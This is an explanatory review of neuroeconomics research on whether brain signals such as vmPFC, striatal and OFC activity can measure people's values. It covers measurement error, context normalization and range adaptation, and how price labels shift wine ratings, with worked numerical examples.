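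People's ratings of how much they liked the snacks predicted their choices far better than brain scans did. The comparison slightly favours the ratings, because people gave them after choosing and may have adjusted them to match their choices. Smith and colleagues did not test whether adding scans to the ratings improved the predictions, so their results don't show that a scan is useful when people can and will answer honestly.

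The model may also have used information other than value signals. Its accuracy fell when the researchers restricted it to the vmPFC and ventral striatum, where the fMRI signal is weak compared with the noise. Activity related to attention or arousal can also help to predict a choice. *Appearance Matters* (Van der Laan, De Ridder and colleagues, 2012) predicted choices between food packages with up to 61.2% accuracy from patterns of activity in areas that included a visual one. The source of the information doesn't matter for forecasting sales, but someone who wants to measure value needs to know whether the model has picked up how much a person wants the food or how eye-catching the packet is.

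### How measurement error limits prediction

Predictions could be poor because people choose inconsistently or because the readings are noisy. In *Neural Random Utility*, Webb, Levy and colleagues (2019) separated these causes using data from an earlier experiment. In that experiment, 12 people looked at 20 goods in the scanner, including DVDs, books and lottery tickets, and afterwards chose between every possible pair, twice. The original analysis predicted that people would choose whichever good had produced more activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, a region that includes the vmPFC. This was right 56% of the time overall, and 83% for goods at opposite ends of the ranking by activity.

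People made the same choice both times for about 90% of the pairs. Webb and colleagues used these repeated choices to estimate how much of the noise came from measurement error. The model predicted both choices from the same brain readings, so an error in those readings would affect both predictions, whereas a random change of mind would usually affect only one choice. They estimated that the standard deviation of the measurement error was about 4.7 times that of the randomness in the person's own valuing and choosing, which means measurement error made up more than 95% of the combined variance. They regard this as an upper bound, because their method treats the errors for different pairs as independent even when the pairs share a good. But in simulations, they still needed a large measurement error to reproduce the pattern of choices.

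Some of this error comes from the scanner and some from the difficulty of picking out the right voxels. Timing also adds error, because the scan measured how people valued each item while they looked at it, and they may have valued it slightly differently when they chose.

Noise also makes brain activity look less important than it is. Suppose the reading is m = z + e, where z is the true activity and e is a random error unrelated to it. In a simple linear model,

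estimated effect = true effect × var(z) / (var(z) + var(e)).

If the measurement error varies as much as the brain activity does, the estimated effect is half the true one. That exact formula doesn't apply to models of choice, but the estimate is still biased toward zero. When Webb and colleagues partially corrected for this bias, their estimate of the effect became about five times larger.

Each lottery ticket offered an even chance of winning a prize, which ranged from $10 to $30 across tickets. People consistently chose tickets with larger prizes over the $10 ticket. The uncorrected model, using medial prefrontal activity, predicted that raising the prize would increase demand by only about 2%. The corrected model predicted an increase of roughly 10%, which was still far too small.

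The correction can't recover information lost to noise, because it estimates the usual size of the errors, not the error in a particular reading. With the correction, the model based on medial prefrontal activity was right 57.9% of the time. A model that used only each good's price and average Amazon rating was right 64.5% of the time, and adding the brain activity to that model raised this to 69.6%. These figures come from testing the models on the same choices used to fit them, but the researchers report that the results held up when they kept half the data back for testing. The scans therefore seem to have captured something about individual tastes that prices and other people's ratings missed. Scanning the 12 people cost about $50,000.

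Webb and colleagues also found that people were less likely to switch between their first and second choices when the difference between the two readings was large. Because the size of the difference mattered, as well as which reading was larger, the researchers call the neural measurement cardinal. But this kind of cardinality concerns how reliably someone will choose one thing over another, not how much better it is for them. Almost everyone who will take $20 over $10 every time may still waver between two jobs, even though the choice of job matters far more to them than $10.

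### Using a weak reading to make honesty pay

Suppose ten neighbours are considering a streetlamp. If each pays according to what they say the lamp is worth to them, each has a reason to understate it, because the lamp will shine on everyone regardless of who pays. If enough of them do this, they won't buy the lamp even when its total value to them exceeds its cost. Economists have proved that, when people's values are private, no rule can always lead the group to the best decision and ensure that nobody pays more than the good is worth to them.

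In 2009 Ian Krajbich, Colin Camerer, John Ledyard and Antonio Rangel got around this result in the laboratory by scanning people's brains. They assigned each person a high or low value for an imaginary public good and trained a program to tell which from fMRI data. According to Webb and colleagues, the program was right about 60% of the time. The tax each person paid depended on both the value they reported and the value the program inferred.

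A simplified version of such a rule shows why 60% can be enough. Suppose understating the lamp's value saves a neighbour T in tax, but she pays a fine F whenever her report disagrees with the scan. If the scan is right with probability q, her expected fine is (1 − q)F when she tells the truth and qF when she lies. Honesty pays, on average, if

F > T / (2q − 1).

With q = 0.6 and T = $10, the fine has to be more than $50. If it is $60, the expected fine is $24 for an honest person and $36 for someone who understates their value, so lying adds $12 in expected fines and saves $10 in tax. The organizers can give everyone $24 in advance so that honest people break even on average. Once everyone reports honestly, the group can compare the total value with the cost.

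This is a clever use of a poor measurement, but four honest people in ten still pay the fine, which leaves them $36 worse off even after the advance payment. The rule also requires the scan to work for each person, not just on average. Smith and colleagues could predict choices no better than chance for nearly half their participants. For someone like that, q is 0.5, so the expected fine is the same whether she lies or not, and no fine, however large, will make honesty more profitable than lying.

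Krajbich and his colleagues could also train their program on correct answers, because they had assigned the values themselves. Nobody assigns people a value for a real streetlamp, so the researchers would have to train the program on something else, such as assigned values in a similar task, and hope that the brain responds to a real lamp in the same way.

### Forecasting what other people will buy

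Brain activity in a small group has sometimes forecast the behaviour of a whole market better than the group's own choices did. In 2017 Alexander Genevsky, Carolyn Yoon and Brian Knutson scanned 30 people who were deciding whether to fund projects from a crowdfunding website. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex and in the nucleus accumbens, which is part of the ventral striatum, predicted each person's decisions. Only activity in the nucleus accumbens forecast which projects the public funded weeks later, and the participants' decisions did not. The researchers found the same pattern in a second study. In 2020 Knutson's group reported a similar result for online videos. Activity in the nucleus accumbens and the anterior insula as each video began helped forecast how much people watched it on YouTube.

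Knutson's group suggest that a person's brain activity could predict strangers' choices better than her own choice does because some components of a choice are more widely shared than others. Many people might feel excited about a film project, but one of them is short of money and another already has too many films to watch. In a sample of 30, these individual circumstances can obscure the shared reaction in people's choices, while activity in the nucleus accumbens may follow that reaction more closely. In a 2025 paper, Genevsky, Lester Tong and Knutson reported that people's choices forecast the market well only when the sample resembled it, whereas activity in the nucleus accumbens was useful even when the sample did not.

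These studies test relatively few products, so the forecasts could be less accurate than they look. But even a perfect forecast would be limited as a measure of an individual's preferences, because it works by leaving out what is particular to each person. If someone doesn't fund a film because she needs the money for rent, her decision is a better guide to her preferences than her initial excitement. Extra dopamine in the nucleus accumbens also made rats work harder for sugar without enjoying it more, so an accurate sales forecast from that area need not mean that buyers will be pleased.

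### Are brain data beside the point?

According to Camerer's *How can neuroscience inform economics* (2004), revealed preference theory treats preferences and choices as the same thing. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended this approach in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008), and Bernheim explains their reasoning in *The Psychology and Neurobiology of Judgment and Decision Making* (2009). Economic theory makes assumptions about patterns of choice. For example, someone who picks tea from a menu of tea, coffee and water should also pick tea when the water runs out. If a person's choices fit patterns like this, her decision utility is just a convenient summary of them. The theory doesn't assume that her brain contains any such quantity, so evidence about whether it does could neither confirm nor refute the theory.

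Bernheim, who also worked on the snack study, shares many of these concerns. He imagines a graduate student who claims he can predict which shoppers will buy milk from a single variable, whether they reach for the carton. The prediction is accurate but worthless to an economist, who wants to know how purchases respond to things like prices and taxes. The same complaint applies to much of the early work in neuroeconomics, which predicted choices from brain activity during the choice itself. Bernheim adds that if two theories of the brain imply different purchases, economists can usually tell them apart by looking at the purchases.

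But economists can only do that when they have the right data, and Bernheim thinks brain data might help when they don't. In his example, people without health insurance may have weighed the costs and benefits and decided that it is too expensive, or they may never have given it much thought. Both theories explain why they are uninsured, but they imply different things about how many would buy insurance if the price fell far below anything seen before. Evidence that these people pay close attention to their health needs and place a high value on insurance would favour the first theory, but it wouldn't prove it, since a low price might itself make people start paying attention. Bernheim also points out that economists can't completely ignore how the brain works, because it has to be capable of producing the choices their theories describe.

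Bernheim put the burden of proof on neuroeconomists, asking them for a new model, derived from brain research, that improves on existing estimates of how something like a tax affects an ordinary economic choice. The snack study avoids the milk-carton problem, because the scans came before people knew they would have a choice to make, but it doesn't meet Bernheim's challenge, since anyone can find out which snack a person prefers by offering her two. Its value depends on whether the method would work for things like coastlines, where nobody can check the answer. Smith and colleagues reply that economists often make predictions they can't check, and that they can reasonably trust a method that has proved reliable across many cases they can check. That is fair, but this method isn't yet reliable enough to trust in that way, because it is right only 60% of the time for new people looking at the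 same kind of snacks.

Gul and Pesendorfer's objection is strongest when the aim is to predict choices. It is weaker when the aim is to judge whether people choose well, because a theory that equates preferences with choices can't answer that question. Brain data could help only if they provided information about people's preferences that their choices don't.

### Learning from mistaken choices

Suppose a woman regularly buys a sugary cereal because she wrongly believes it is low in sugar, and would buy a different one if she knew the truth. Researchers scan her while she looks at various cereals and train a decoder, a program that infers something from brain activity, to predict what she buys. Her brain responds strongly to the sugary cereal because she thinks it is healthy, and the decoder learns that this response goes with buying. Training would treat any prediction that she would choose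 the other cereal as an error and adjust the decoder's weights, so a perfect decoder would reproduce her mistake every time.

The decoder can't check whether her choices were mistaken, because it counts as correct when it matches what she chose. A less noisy scanner would only make it better at predicting the mistaken purchase. An AI system trained on the decoder's output would learn the same mistake.

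Predicting new choices doesn't remove the circularity either. Camerer notes that revealed preference theory escapes a similar charge by assuming that people are consistent. If someone chooses A over B today, the theory predicts that she will do so again, and she might not. A decoder's predictions can also turn out wrong, so they are testable. But they are predictions about what she will choose, and she may consistently choose the wrong cereal.

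Random slips are different, because a decoder could still correctly identify what the person wanted. If someone who prefers tea presses the button for coffee one time in 20, a decoder trained on many of her choices could learn to predict tea every time, including when she pressed the wrong button. In practice, these cases would be hard to recognize. A decoder with the 61% accuracy of the snack study disagrees with 39 choices in every 100. If five of the 100 choices are slips, at least 34 of the disagreements are the decoder's errors.

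Researchers could avoid training a decoder by measuring a region that earlier studies have linked to value, such as the vmPFC. If those studies located the signal through other people's choices, it wouldn't be fitted to this woman's habits, but behaviour would still be the standard for identifying value. Her false belief about the cereal would also affect the reading, even if the researchers had never seen her shop.

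Bucher, Yan and colleagues, in *Neurally Revealed Preference and Beliefs over Resolving Uncertainty*, start from a theory of what a signal represents instead of training a decoder on choices. They use activity in the ventral striatum as a measure of reward prediction error. If a prize is worth V to someone and she expects to win it with probability p, then, counting a loss as zero, her prediction error on winning is

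V − pV = (1 − p)V.

An error of 10 could mean that she values the prize at 20 and thought she had a 50% chance, or that she values it at 40 and thought she had a 75% chance. Experimenters can't separate her preferences from her beliefs with one reading alone. But if they know either how much she values the prize or what she thought her chances were, they can work out the other.

In one experiment, people gradually learn the chance that a wheel of fortune will win them $25 or $50. At some point they state what probability of winning $50 would be as good as the gamble. In a behavioural pilot with 55 people, these answers closely followed the true chances when the prizes were the same, and were slightly pessimistic while part of the wheel was still hidden. The brain scanning, still under way in 2022, was meant to test whether the preferences and beliefs inferred from the ventral striatum agree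 with those inferred from behaviour. Agreement would support the theory but would not show whether the preferences were mistaken.

Researchers could also train a decoder on something other than ordinary choices, such as how much people enjoy a food while eating it or what they buy after reading the label. A decoder trained on the woman's informed purchases might correctly predict that she would be happier with the other cereal. But the researchers would first need a reason, independent of the decoder, to treat her informed purchases as a better guide than her uninformed ones.

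## What does context normalization do to the measuring scale?

The same option often produces a different value signal when its context changes, so even a noise-free reading of brain activity would be hard to interpret. Researchers have studied two main forms of this context normalization. In divisive normalization, the brain divides the response to each option by a sum over all the options. In range adaptation, the response stretches or shrinks to fit the range of values on offer.

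### Dividing by everything on offer

The simplest formula for divisive normalization is

R_i = K × V_i / (σ + ΣV_j).

R_i is the response to option i, for example in spikes per second. V_i is the value of option i, and ΣV_j is the sum of the values of all the options on offer, including option i. K is the highest response possible. The constant σ (sigma) controls how quickly the response approaches K. The response to an option that appears alone is half of K when the option's value equals σ. Neuroscientists first used this kind of formula for vision, where a neuron's response to one stimulus can fall when other stimuli appear with it (Louie, Glimcher and Webb, 2015, *Adaptive neural coding*).

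Suppose K is 100 and σ is 10, and a woman is choosing between a snack worth 20 to her and a snack worth 10. The denominator is 10 + 20 + 10 = 40, so the better snack produces a response of 100 × 20/40 = 50, and the other produces 25. The table shows how these responses change with the set of options.

| Values on offer | Response to the snack worth 20 | Response to the snack worth 10 |
|---|---|---|
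| 20 and 10 | 50 | 25 |
| 20 and 70 | 20 | not on offer |
| 10 alone | not on offer | 50 |
| 20, 10 and 70 | 18.2 | 9.1 |

A response of 50 could come from the better snack with the worse one beside it, or from the worse snack on its own. Next to something worth 70, the better snack produces a response of only 20. Comparing that 20 with the 50 from the worse snack alone would wrongly suggest that the woman prefers the worse snack. So when the options differ from one reading to the next, the signal can fail even as an ordinal measure.

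Within a single set of options, the ranking stays the same because the formula divides every value by the same number, but the gaps between values can change. Adding an option worth 70 to the original pair shrinks the gap between the two snacks from 25 to about 9. If each reading has an independent, bell-shaped error with a standard deviation of 10, a researcher ranking the two snacks from one reading each would misrank them about 4% of the time with two options and about 26% of the time with three.

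The woman's own brain may face the same difficulty, since it also has to compare noisy signals. Louie, Khaw and Glimcher (2013) tested this in monkeys and people in *Normalization is a general neural mechanism for context-dependent decision making*. *Choice Set Effects* (Dean, 2022) describes the human experiment, in which 40 people bid on 30 snacks and then chose from sets of three. As the value of the worst snack in a set rose, people chose the better of the other two less reliably. However, *Consistent patterns of distractor effects during decision making* is part of a continuing dispute about how a third option affects choices.

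### Working backwards from the readings

A researcher who knew exactly how the brain had rescaled the values could undo the rescaling. Adding up the responses to all the options gives ΣR = K × ΣV / (σ + ΣV), and rearranging this gives

ΣV = σ × ΣR / (K − ΣR).

In the example, the responses of 50 and 25 add up to 75, so the values add up to 10 × 75/25 = 30. The denominator of the original formula was therefore 40, and multiplying each response by 40/100 gives the original values, 20 and 10.

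This works only if the researcher knows K and σ and measures the response to every option. It also magnifies errors. If she reads 55 instead of 50 for the better snack, the sum becomes 80 and the calculated total rises from 30 to 40. The two calculated values are then 27.5 and 12.5, so the worse snack looks 25% more valuable than it is, even though she measured its response correctly.

The problem gets worse as the sum of the responses approaches K. With all three options available, the responses add up to about 91. Overestimating that sum by the same 5 points gives an estimated total of about 234 when the true total is 100. If the error raises the sum of the responses to 100 or more, the formula gives no usable answer.

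Measuring every response separately is also harder with fMRI than with electrodes. In some brain areas, different neurons respond to different options, so electrodes can pick out the response to each, but a voxel may mix the responses. If the combined reading is 75, the formula could recover at most the options' total value of 30, which could be split as 20 and 10 or as 29 and 1.

A researcher can avoid some of these calculations by comparing options only with others in the same set. Within a set, the ratio of two responses equals the ratio of the two values, because the rest of the formula cancels out. The better snack produces twice the response of the worse one whether or not the third option is there. If the researcher showed a $5 note beside everything she tested, she could express each value as a multiple of the value of $5 without knowing K or σ.

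But this shortcut depends on the formula's exact form. Webb, Glimcher and Louie (2013), in *Rationalizing Context-Dependent Preferences*, give a more general version that raises each value to a power. If that power were 2, an option worth twice as much as another would produce four times the response. Many neurons also fire when nothing valuable is present, which makes the ratio of responses smaller than the ratio of values. Before trusting a ratio, the researcher would have to estimate both the power and the background firing, which would require values she already knew.

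### A scale without a unit

Even perfect readings would leave one thing unknown. Multiplying every value and σ by the same number c leaves the response unchanged:

K × cV_i / (cσ + ΣcV_j) = K × V_i / (σ + ΣV_j).

Snacks worth 60 and 30, with σ at 30, produce responses of 50 and 25, and so do snacks worth 20 and 10, with σ at 10. A researcher can't distinguish these two cases using any set of readings.

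K doesn't cause this problem, because it is a level of brain activity that researchers can estimate from the strongest responses they see. But σ is an amount of value, so giving it a number assumes a unit. In their simulations, Louie and colleagues use arbitrary units for value and choose K to give realistic firing rates. Arbitrary units are enough for a theory of choice, where only the relative sizes of values matter, but they don't show whether the snacks are worth a lot to the woman or very little.

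A researcher could set $1 as one unit and work out σ in dollars, but she would only get values in dollars, which she could have got from an auction. If σ differs between people, their readings are even harder to compare than their bids.

σ may also change within one person. Louie and colleagues describe a version of the formula in which σ depends on recently encountered values, with the latest usually counting most. Suppose a run of excellent snacks raises σ from 10 to 30. The original pair of snacks now produces responses of about 33 and 17, which add up to 50. A researcher who still believed that σ was 10 would calculate a total value of 10 instead of 30. AI developers who pooled readings from many sessions to train a system would run into the same difficulty.

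If all of a person's options became three times as good and σ also tripled, the responses would return to their original levels despite the large improvement.

In 2015, Louie and colleagues knew of no clear evidence that a single brain area adjusts both to the options currently on offer and to recent ones. In *Multiple timescales of normalized value coding underlie adaptive choice behavior*, Jan Zimmermann and colleagues later used a model that combines a fast circuit for the current options with a slow circuit for recent rewards to explain changes in how consistently monkeys chose. The evidence came from behaviour, and the researchers did not claim to know where in the brain the slow circuit would be.

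### Where the formula fits

The first evidence that value signals follow this formula came from the parietal area where Platt and Glimcher had found that activity varied with the reward for an eye movement. Each neuron there responds to one part of the visual field. Louie, Grattan and Glimcher (2011), in *Reward-value based gain control*, kept the reward for looking at a neuron's part of the field constant and varied the rewards for looking elsewhere. The neuron fired less as the other targets became more valuable. Divisive normalization fitted the recordings better than several other formulas, including one based on differences in value and one based on each option's share of the total.

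Because the share formula fits less well, the responses retain some information about how good the options are overall, which helps measurement. If σ were zero, each response would depend only on the option's share of the total value. Snacks worth 20 and 10 would produce responses of 67 and 33, and so would jewels worth 20,000 and 10,000. With σ at 10, doubling the value of both snacks raises the responses from 50 and 25 to about 57 and 29. Such differences become harder to detect as the values grow.

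These experiments measured value by the amount of liquid the monkey could earn, so they can't show that equal steps in V are equal steps in worth to the monkey. Even if the second half of a large drink matters less to a thirsty monkey than the first half, a formula based on volume could still fit the firing rates well, because the exponent in the general version can adjust for the difference.

Evidence for divisive normalization is weaker in the regions where researchers most often look for value. *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant* (Padoa-Schioppa and Assad, 2008) reported no effect of the alternative juice. *Free choice shapes normalized value signals in medial orbitofrontal cortex* (Yamada et al., 2018) did report divisive normalization in the monkey medial OFC, but its effect changed with the kind of choice the monkey faced. A correction worked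 out in one task might therefore be wrong in another, even for the same neurons.

Experiments on how people learn from rewards also count against the formula. *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning* reports that divisive normalization poorly describes the values people learn, and that there is little neural evidence for it in the main valuation regions. Areas involved in perception and attention, such as the parietal cortex, might still use it. A researcher therefore can't assume that the formula from the parietal recordings is the right one to reverse in the vmPFC.

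### Stretching to fit the range

Range adaptation depends on the best and worst values on offer, not on their sum. If adaptation is complete, the response to an option worth V is

R = R_low + (R_high − R_low) × (V − V_min) / (V_max − V_min),

where V_min and V_max are the lowest and highest values in the current context, and R_low and R_high are the responses to them.

Suppose a neuron's firing rises from 0 to 40 spikes per second as the value of an option rises from 0 to 10, so each unit of value adds 4 spikes per second. In a later session, the options are worth between 0 and 20 and the firing range stays the same, so each unit adds 2. An option worth 10 then produces 20 spikes per second instead of 40. Within each session, firing rates still preserve the ranking of the options and the relative gaps between them. For example, the difference in firing between options worth 2 and 6 is twice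 the difference between options worth 6 and 8 in both sessions. But a researcher can't use firing rates to compare values across sessions without knowing the range of values in each.

In 2009, Padoa-Schioppa reported this effect in neurons from the monkey OFC. The widest range of values in a recording session was about five times the narrowest. Firing rose steeply with value in sessions with a narrow range and more gently in sessions with a wide one. Louie and colleagues describe OFC activity as adapting strongly to recent rewards but apparently not to the other options in the current choice. A neuron can therefore keep the same response when the alternative juice changes and still rescale when rewards increase across the whole session.

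*BOLD Subjective Value Signals Exhibit Robust Range Adaptation* (Cox and Kable, 2014) looked for the same effect with fMRI. People chose between a fixed immediate payment and a delayed payment that varied from trial to trial. The delayed payments covered a narrow range of subjective value in one condition and a wide range in the other. Brain activity followed subjective value in the vmPFC, the ventral striatum, and the posterior and anterior cingulate cortex. In the narrow condition, the same increase in value tended to produce a larger increase in BOLD. No region showed a reliably wider span of activity when the range of values was wider.

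The change in slope was statistically significant in the posterior cingulate cortex and the ventral striatum, but not in the vmPFC. The vmPFC's scale may still change with context, because noise can easily hide a real change and other fMRI studies have reported context-dependent value signals there. In the other two regions, a researcher who took a steep slope as a sign that someone cared intensely about money could be misled by the range of payments in the experiment.

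### How much absolute information survives

In many experiments, widening the range of values also raises the maximum, so neurons that adapt only to the maximum can seem to adapt to the range. Conen and Padoa-Schioppa separated the two possibilities in *Neuronal Adaptation to the Value Range in the Macaque Orbitofrontal Cortex* (2019; preprint 2018). They found that monkey OFC neurons adapt to both the highest and the lowest value, but only partially.

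Partial adaptation preserves some of the information about value that complete adaptation would erase. In the earlier example, doubling the range cuts the response to an option worth 10 from 40 to 20 spikes per second if adaptation is complete, and leaves it at 40 if there is no adaptation. With adaptation halfway between, the response might be 30, and the new best option, worth 20, would produce 60. The best option in the first session produced only 40, so a researcher could tell that the second session offered more.

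Conen and Padoa-Schioppa also found that the baseline response was higher when the lowest value in a session was higher. With complete adaptation, the worst option in every session would produce the same activity, however good it was. The higher baseline shows that the neurons retain some information about absolute value. To measure absolute value from this activity, a researcher would need to know how far the neurons had adapted, and neurons may differ in how much and how fast they adapt.

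Adaptation can depend on more than the current session. *Adaptation of utility functions to reward distribution in rhesus monkeys* reports that monkeys only partly rescaled the value of juice to fit the current block of choices. Activity in the OFC also adapted partly to the block and partly to the wider history of rewards. Experimenters can control the current block, but they can't control every reward the animal received before it.

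### Why choices change less than the signal

If the brain chose by comparing firing rates, range adaptation would distort choices. Suppose a monkey values one drop of grape juice as much as two drops of apple juice. The experimenters offer up to 5 drops of grape or 10 of apple, and each juice has its own neurons, which fire at 40 spikes per second for the largest amount. One drop of grape then produces 8 spikes per second, and so do two drops of apple. Now the experimenters start offering up to 20 drops of apple. If the apple neurons adapt fully, two drops of apple produce only 4 spikes per second, so the monkey would want four drops of apple, instead of two, in exchange for one drop of grape.

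Rustichini, Conen and colleagues (2017) point out in *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* that uncorrected adaptation would bias choices in this way, but that preferences do not show this bias. Some later stage of the decision must compensate, for instance by giving more weight to the apple neurons when their slope falls. Anyone measuring value from the apple neurons would have to make the same correction without knowing how the monkey's brain makes it.

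*Efficient value synthesis in the orbitofrontal cortex explains how loss aversion adapts* discusses a possible mechanism in which experience strengthens or weakens the connections to the neurons that compare options, cancelling out the adaptation. It also considers a different explanation, that orbitofrontal neurons may construct the value of a gamble by weighing its possible gains against its possible losses, rather than pass on a value calculated elsewhere in the brain. In that case, the range of gains and losses on offer could affect how the brain combines them, and there might be no original value for a researcher to recover by reversing the adaptation.

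People's bids shift a little with context. An auction removes one source of rescaling because it usually shows one item at a time, whereas a choice task presents two or more together. *Electrophysiological population dynamics reveal context dependencies during decision making* mentions this difference in explaining why its researchers used an auction. But items that people saw earlier may still affect their bids. In *Normalized value coding explains dynamic adaptation in the human valuation process*, Khaw, Glimcher and Louie (2017) tested this by asking 43 people to bid three times on each of 30 snacks. Between the first and second rounds of bidding, most of them spent 300 trials rating the pleasantness of either the ten snacks they had valued most or the ten they had valued least. Before the third round, they rated the ten from the other end of their list.

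People bid an average of five cents less after the run of favourites than after the run of snacks they cared little about, or roughly 3% of average bids of about $1.50 to $1.80. One person's bids differed by 30 cents. The effect was strongest in the first few bids and faded as people saw the full mix of snacks again. It also appeared for the ten snacks in the middle of each person's list, which they had not rated, so it wasn't just boredom with pictures they had seen 30 times.

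Khaw and colleagues fitted the bids with the formula

predicted bid = K × V_t / (1 + α × sum of the last N values),

where V_t is the value of the current snack and α sets how strongly past values count. Here K is just a scaling factor that turns the result into dollars. They used the last 60 values, and the model reproduced both the drop after favourites and its gradual fading. But they recorded no brain activity, so they could not say whether neurons that adapt to recent rewards caused the change in bids.

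A 3% shift is small compared with the effect of complete range adaptation on a neuron, where doubling the range halves the slope. This fits the idea that the brain corrects for most of the adaptation before a person acts. The shift still matters for calibration because researchers test neural value signals against bids. If context moves the bids and the signal in the same direction, the two can agree in every session even though neither keeps a fixed scale.

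### Limited neurons

The usual explanation for context normalization is efficient coding, which the neuroscientist Horace Barlow proposed for the senses in 1961. Neurons have a maximum firing rate, firing uses energy, and the same input doesn't always produce the same response. A neural code is efficient if it uses this limited capacity to distinguish the inputs an animal is likely to meet. Webb, Glimcher and Louie give the example of black type on a newspaper, which looks much the same in a dark room and in bright sunlight because the eye registers brightness relative to the surroundings.

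Padoa-Schioppa's laboratory at Washington University in St. Louis points out that the same person might choose between goods worth a few dollars on one occasion and thousands on another. Suppose a neuron can fire at up to 100 spikes per second. If its scale always ran from $0 to $10,000, a $1 difference between two sandwiches would change its firing by a hundredth of a spike per second, too little to distinguish from noise. If the scale adapts to a lunch menu that runs from $0 to $10, the same $1 difference changes its firing by 10 spikes per second.

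Traditional theories of rational choice treat dependence on irrelevant context as an error because they compare people with an ideal chooser who assigns each option a fixed, exact value. Webb, Glimcher and Louie instead compare divisive normalization with other ways of using the same limited, noisy neurons. They argue that it produces the fewest choice errors possible under those limits, and *Pairwise Attribute Normalization* (2019) restates that conclusion. On this view, someone who picks the second-best sandwich from a long menu has still made a mistake, but a brain with the same resources and a different code would make more mistakes overall. Glimcher (2022) similarly describes inconsistent choice as an efficient compromise between precision and the resources that precision requires.

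A code's efficiency depends on the environment and the goal. Bucher, Brandenburger and their colleagues designed an experiment around the theoretical result that divisive normalization maximizes information only when values follow a Pareto distribution, in which small values are common and very large ones are rare. If sandwiches were equally likely to be worth any amount up to $10, a different code would carry more information. Rustichini and colleagues judge efficiency by expected payoff instead of information, because confusing two options matters less when they are worth nearly the same. They conclude that, by this standard, range adaptation is optimal for OFC neurons, whose firing increases almost linearly with value.

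The adaptation that Conen and Padoa-Schioppa found falls short of that ideal. In their simulated decision circuit, the higher baseline made choices more variable and lowered the expected payoff in contexts where all the values were high. This could be a flaw, or it could result from keeping information that the animal needs for other decisions. If a monkey's neurons adapted completely, it could pick the best fruit on a tree but couldn't tell from those neurons whether the tree was worth staying in.

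A neural code can use neurons sensibly and still give researchers a poor measurement. The eye's adjustment to light lets us read both indoors and outdoors, but it also makes the eye a bad light meter. A researcher can read an adapted value signal on a fixed scale only if she knows the context it adapted to. In the laboratory, she can list every snack and every payment. When someone is choosing a flat, the context might be the three flats they saw today, the dozen they saw last month, or the house they grew up in, and the researcher can't tell from the signal alone which of these set the scale.

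## What does the signal show when prices, expectations or brain stimulation change it?

A price label can change a neural value signal even when the product stays the same. In *Marketing actions can modulate neural representations of experienced pleasantness*, Plassmann, O'Doherty and colleagues (2008) scanned 20 people while they tasted three Cabernet Sauvignons that they thought were five different wines. One was priced at $5 on some trials and $45 on others, another at $10 or $90, and the third always at $35. The experimenters told participants the study was about how the time spent tasting a wine affects its flavour.

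Plassmann and colleagues found that people rated the same wine as more pleasant when it had a higher price, and that activity in the medial OFC rose too. They found no effect of price in the areas that handle basic taste, such as the insula. When people tasted the wines again eight weeks later without prices, their ratings no longer differed.

*What Can the Brain Teach Us about Winemaking?* reports a study in which people tasted wines with more or less alcohol that the researchers had chosen to be equally pleasant. Activity in the right insula and the cerebellum differed between the wines, but OFC activity did not. Together, the two studies suggest that OFC activity follows how much people say they like a wine, and that activity in other areas follows what is in it.

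Schmidt, Skvortsova and colleagues (2017), in *How context alters value*, repeated the price experiment with three red wines that each cost €12 in shops. They recruited 54 people but excluded 24, mostly for moving their heads. The other 30 tasted each wine with a price of €3, €6 or €18. On a nine-point scale, the average rating was 4.19 at €3 and 5.21 at €18. In a blind tasting a week later it was 5.03, so the low price lowered ratings much more than the high price raised them. The blind tasting used larger sips on a different day, so this comparison is rougher than the one between prices. Unlike the original study, this one found a response to price in the insula.

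*Half-Blind Tasting* (2020) found a similar imbalance in choices, without deceiving anyone. In a small sample, people chose between a bottle with a visible price and a "mystery" bottle with no price shown. About 75% chose the mystery bottle over a $5 bottle, but only about 60% chose a $50 bottle over the mystery one. High prices can still have an effect. Nestle (2021), in *Study: how wines taste depends on what you think they cost*, describes a field experiment with 140 people by Christoph Werner and colleagues. They found that a falsely high price made a budget wine more pleasant, although people who tasted blind liked it as much as the expensive wines.

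### Did the wine taste better?

Baba Shiv, who worked on the original study, said in a Stanford announcement (2008) that price was "changing people's experiences with a product". Antonio Rangel, another researcher on the study, said in Caltech's *Wine Study Shows Price Influences Perception* that it pointed to a way that prices affect consumers' experience, and so sales. But higher ratings and stronger OFC activity don't prove that the wine tasted better.

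There are three ways to read a shift in a neural value signal:

| What changed | Enjoyment of the sip | Effort to get another sip | Brain reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| The experience | Changes | Usually changes | Changes |
| Motivation, without the experience | Stays the same | Changes | Changes |
| Only the measured signal | Stays the same | Stays the same | Changes |

If the $90 price changed the experience, people really did enjoy the wine more. If it changed only their motivation, they wanted the wine more without enjoying it more, much as extra dopamine made rats work harder for sugar without liking it more. If it changed only the measured signal, the same brain region may also respond to something else, such as the sight of a high price.

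A price can change how much people say they enjoy a wine without changing how much they actually enjoy it. Someone who can't tell the wines apart might give one a high score because she reasons that a $90 bottle must be good, or because she thinks the experimenters want that answer. Plassmann and colleagues acknowledged the second possibility.

One way to check is to vary when people learn about the product. If the information changes the experience, it should have more effect before the sip than after it, but the timing should matter much less if people only use the information to choose a score. In 2006, Leonard Lee, Shane Frederick and Dan Ariely tested this in pubs with beer that contained a little balsamic vinegar. People who heard about the vinegar before tasting were much less likely to prefer that beer than people who heard about it afterwards, which suggests that the information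 changed how the beer tasted.

Researchers could test for a change in motivation by measuring how hard people will work for another sip, or how much they will pay for one they must drink immediately. If effort rises with the price label while enjoyment stays the same, the label has changed only motivation. If neither changes, the brain reading must have shifted for some other reason.

The wine studies don't include all of these tests. Schmidt and colleagues made people pay a tenth of the labelled price on half the trials, and paying didn't change their ratings. But nobody could refuse a sip or ask for more, so the experiment didn't measure motivation. The price also stayed on the screen while people tasted, so it is hard to separate the brain's response to the wine from its response to the price.

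Schmidt and colleagues did examine whether brain activity could account for the effect of price on ratings. They used mediation analysis, which in its simplest form divides the effect into two parts:

total effect = a × b + direct effect.

Here a is the effect of price on activity in a brain area, and b is the change in rating that goes with each extra unit of activity when the price is held constant. Suppose the higher price raises the rating by 1 point and activity by 2 units. If each unit goes with a rating 0.3 points higher, activity in the area accounts for 0.6 points. The other 0.4 is the direct effect, which the measured activity doesn't explain.

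In the real data, activity in the vmPFC, the ventral striatum and the anterior prefrontal cortex accounted for part of the effect of price on the ratings, but not all of it. The researchers had chosen these regions in advance, and none of the results passed a stricter correction for searching the whole brain. The analysis can't prove that the activity caused the ratings, because the experimenters changed the prices but only observed the activity.

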